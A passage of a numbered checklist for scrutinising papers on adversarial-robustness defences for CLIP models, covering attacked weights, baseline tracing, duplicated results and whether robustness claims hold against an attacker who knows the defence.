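2. **Find the attacked model.** The paper should say which weights the attacker used for the trained models and which for the test-time defences. If it doesn't, nearly equal clean and robust scores suggest a transferred attack. A robust score above the clean one, such as MAC's 31.3% against 28.0% on aircraft with ViT-L/14, needs an explanation.
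3. **Trace the baselines.** Look up a few scores in the papers that introduced the rival methods. If they match to the decimal, check that the attack steps, budget and CLIP version match too.
4. **Look for the same system twice.** TeCoA's two robust accuracies in the R-TPT paper are easy to spot once the tables are side by side.
5. **Subtract the simple baseline.** Compare the defence with its own base model and with plain averaging over the same number of altered copies.
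6. **Ask where the settings came from.** This includes thresholds, numbers of steps and checkpoints. Clean and robust accuracy must come from the same settings.
7. **Recalculate one average**, and see whether one or two datasets decide the ranking.
8. **Read the claim again.** "More robust than adversarial training" needs an attack on the whole of each system. Without one, the authors can claim only robustness against an attacker who does not know the defence.

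A paper that fails the second or last check needs new attacks or a narrower claim. An extra column, a corrected number or a sentence in the caption can fix most other failures.
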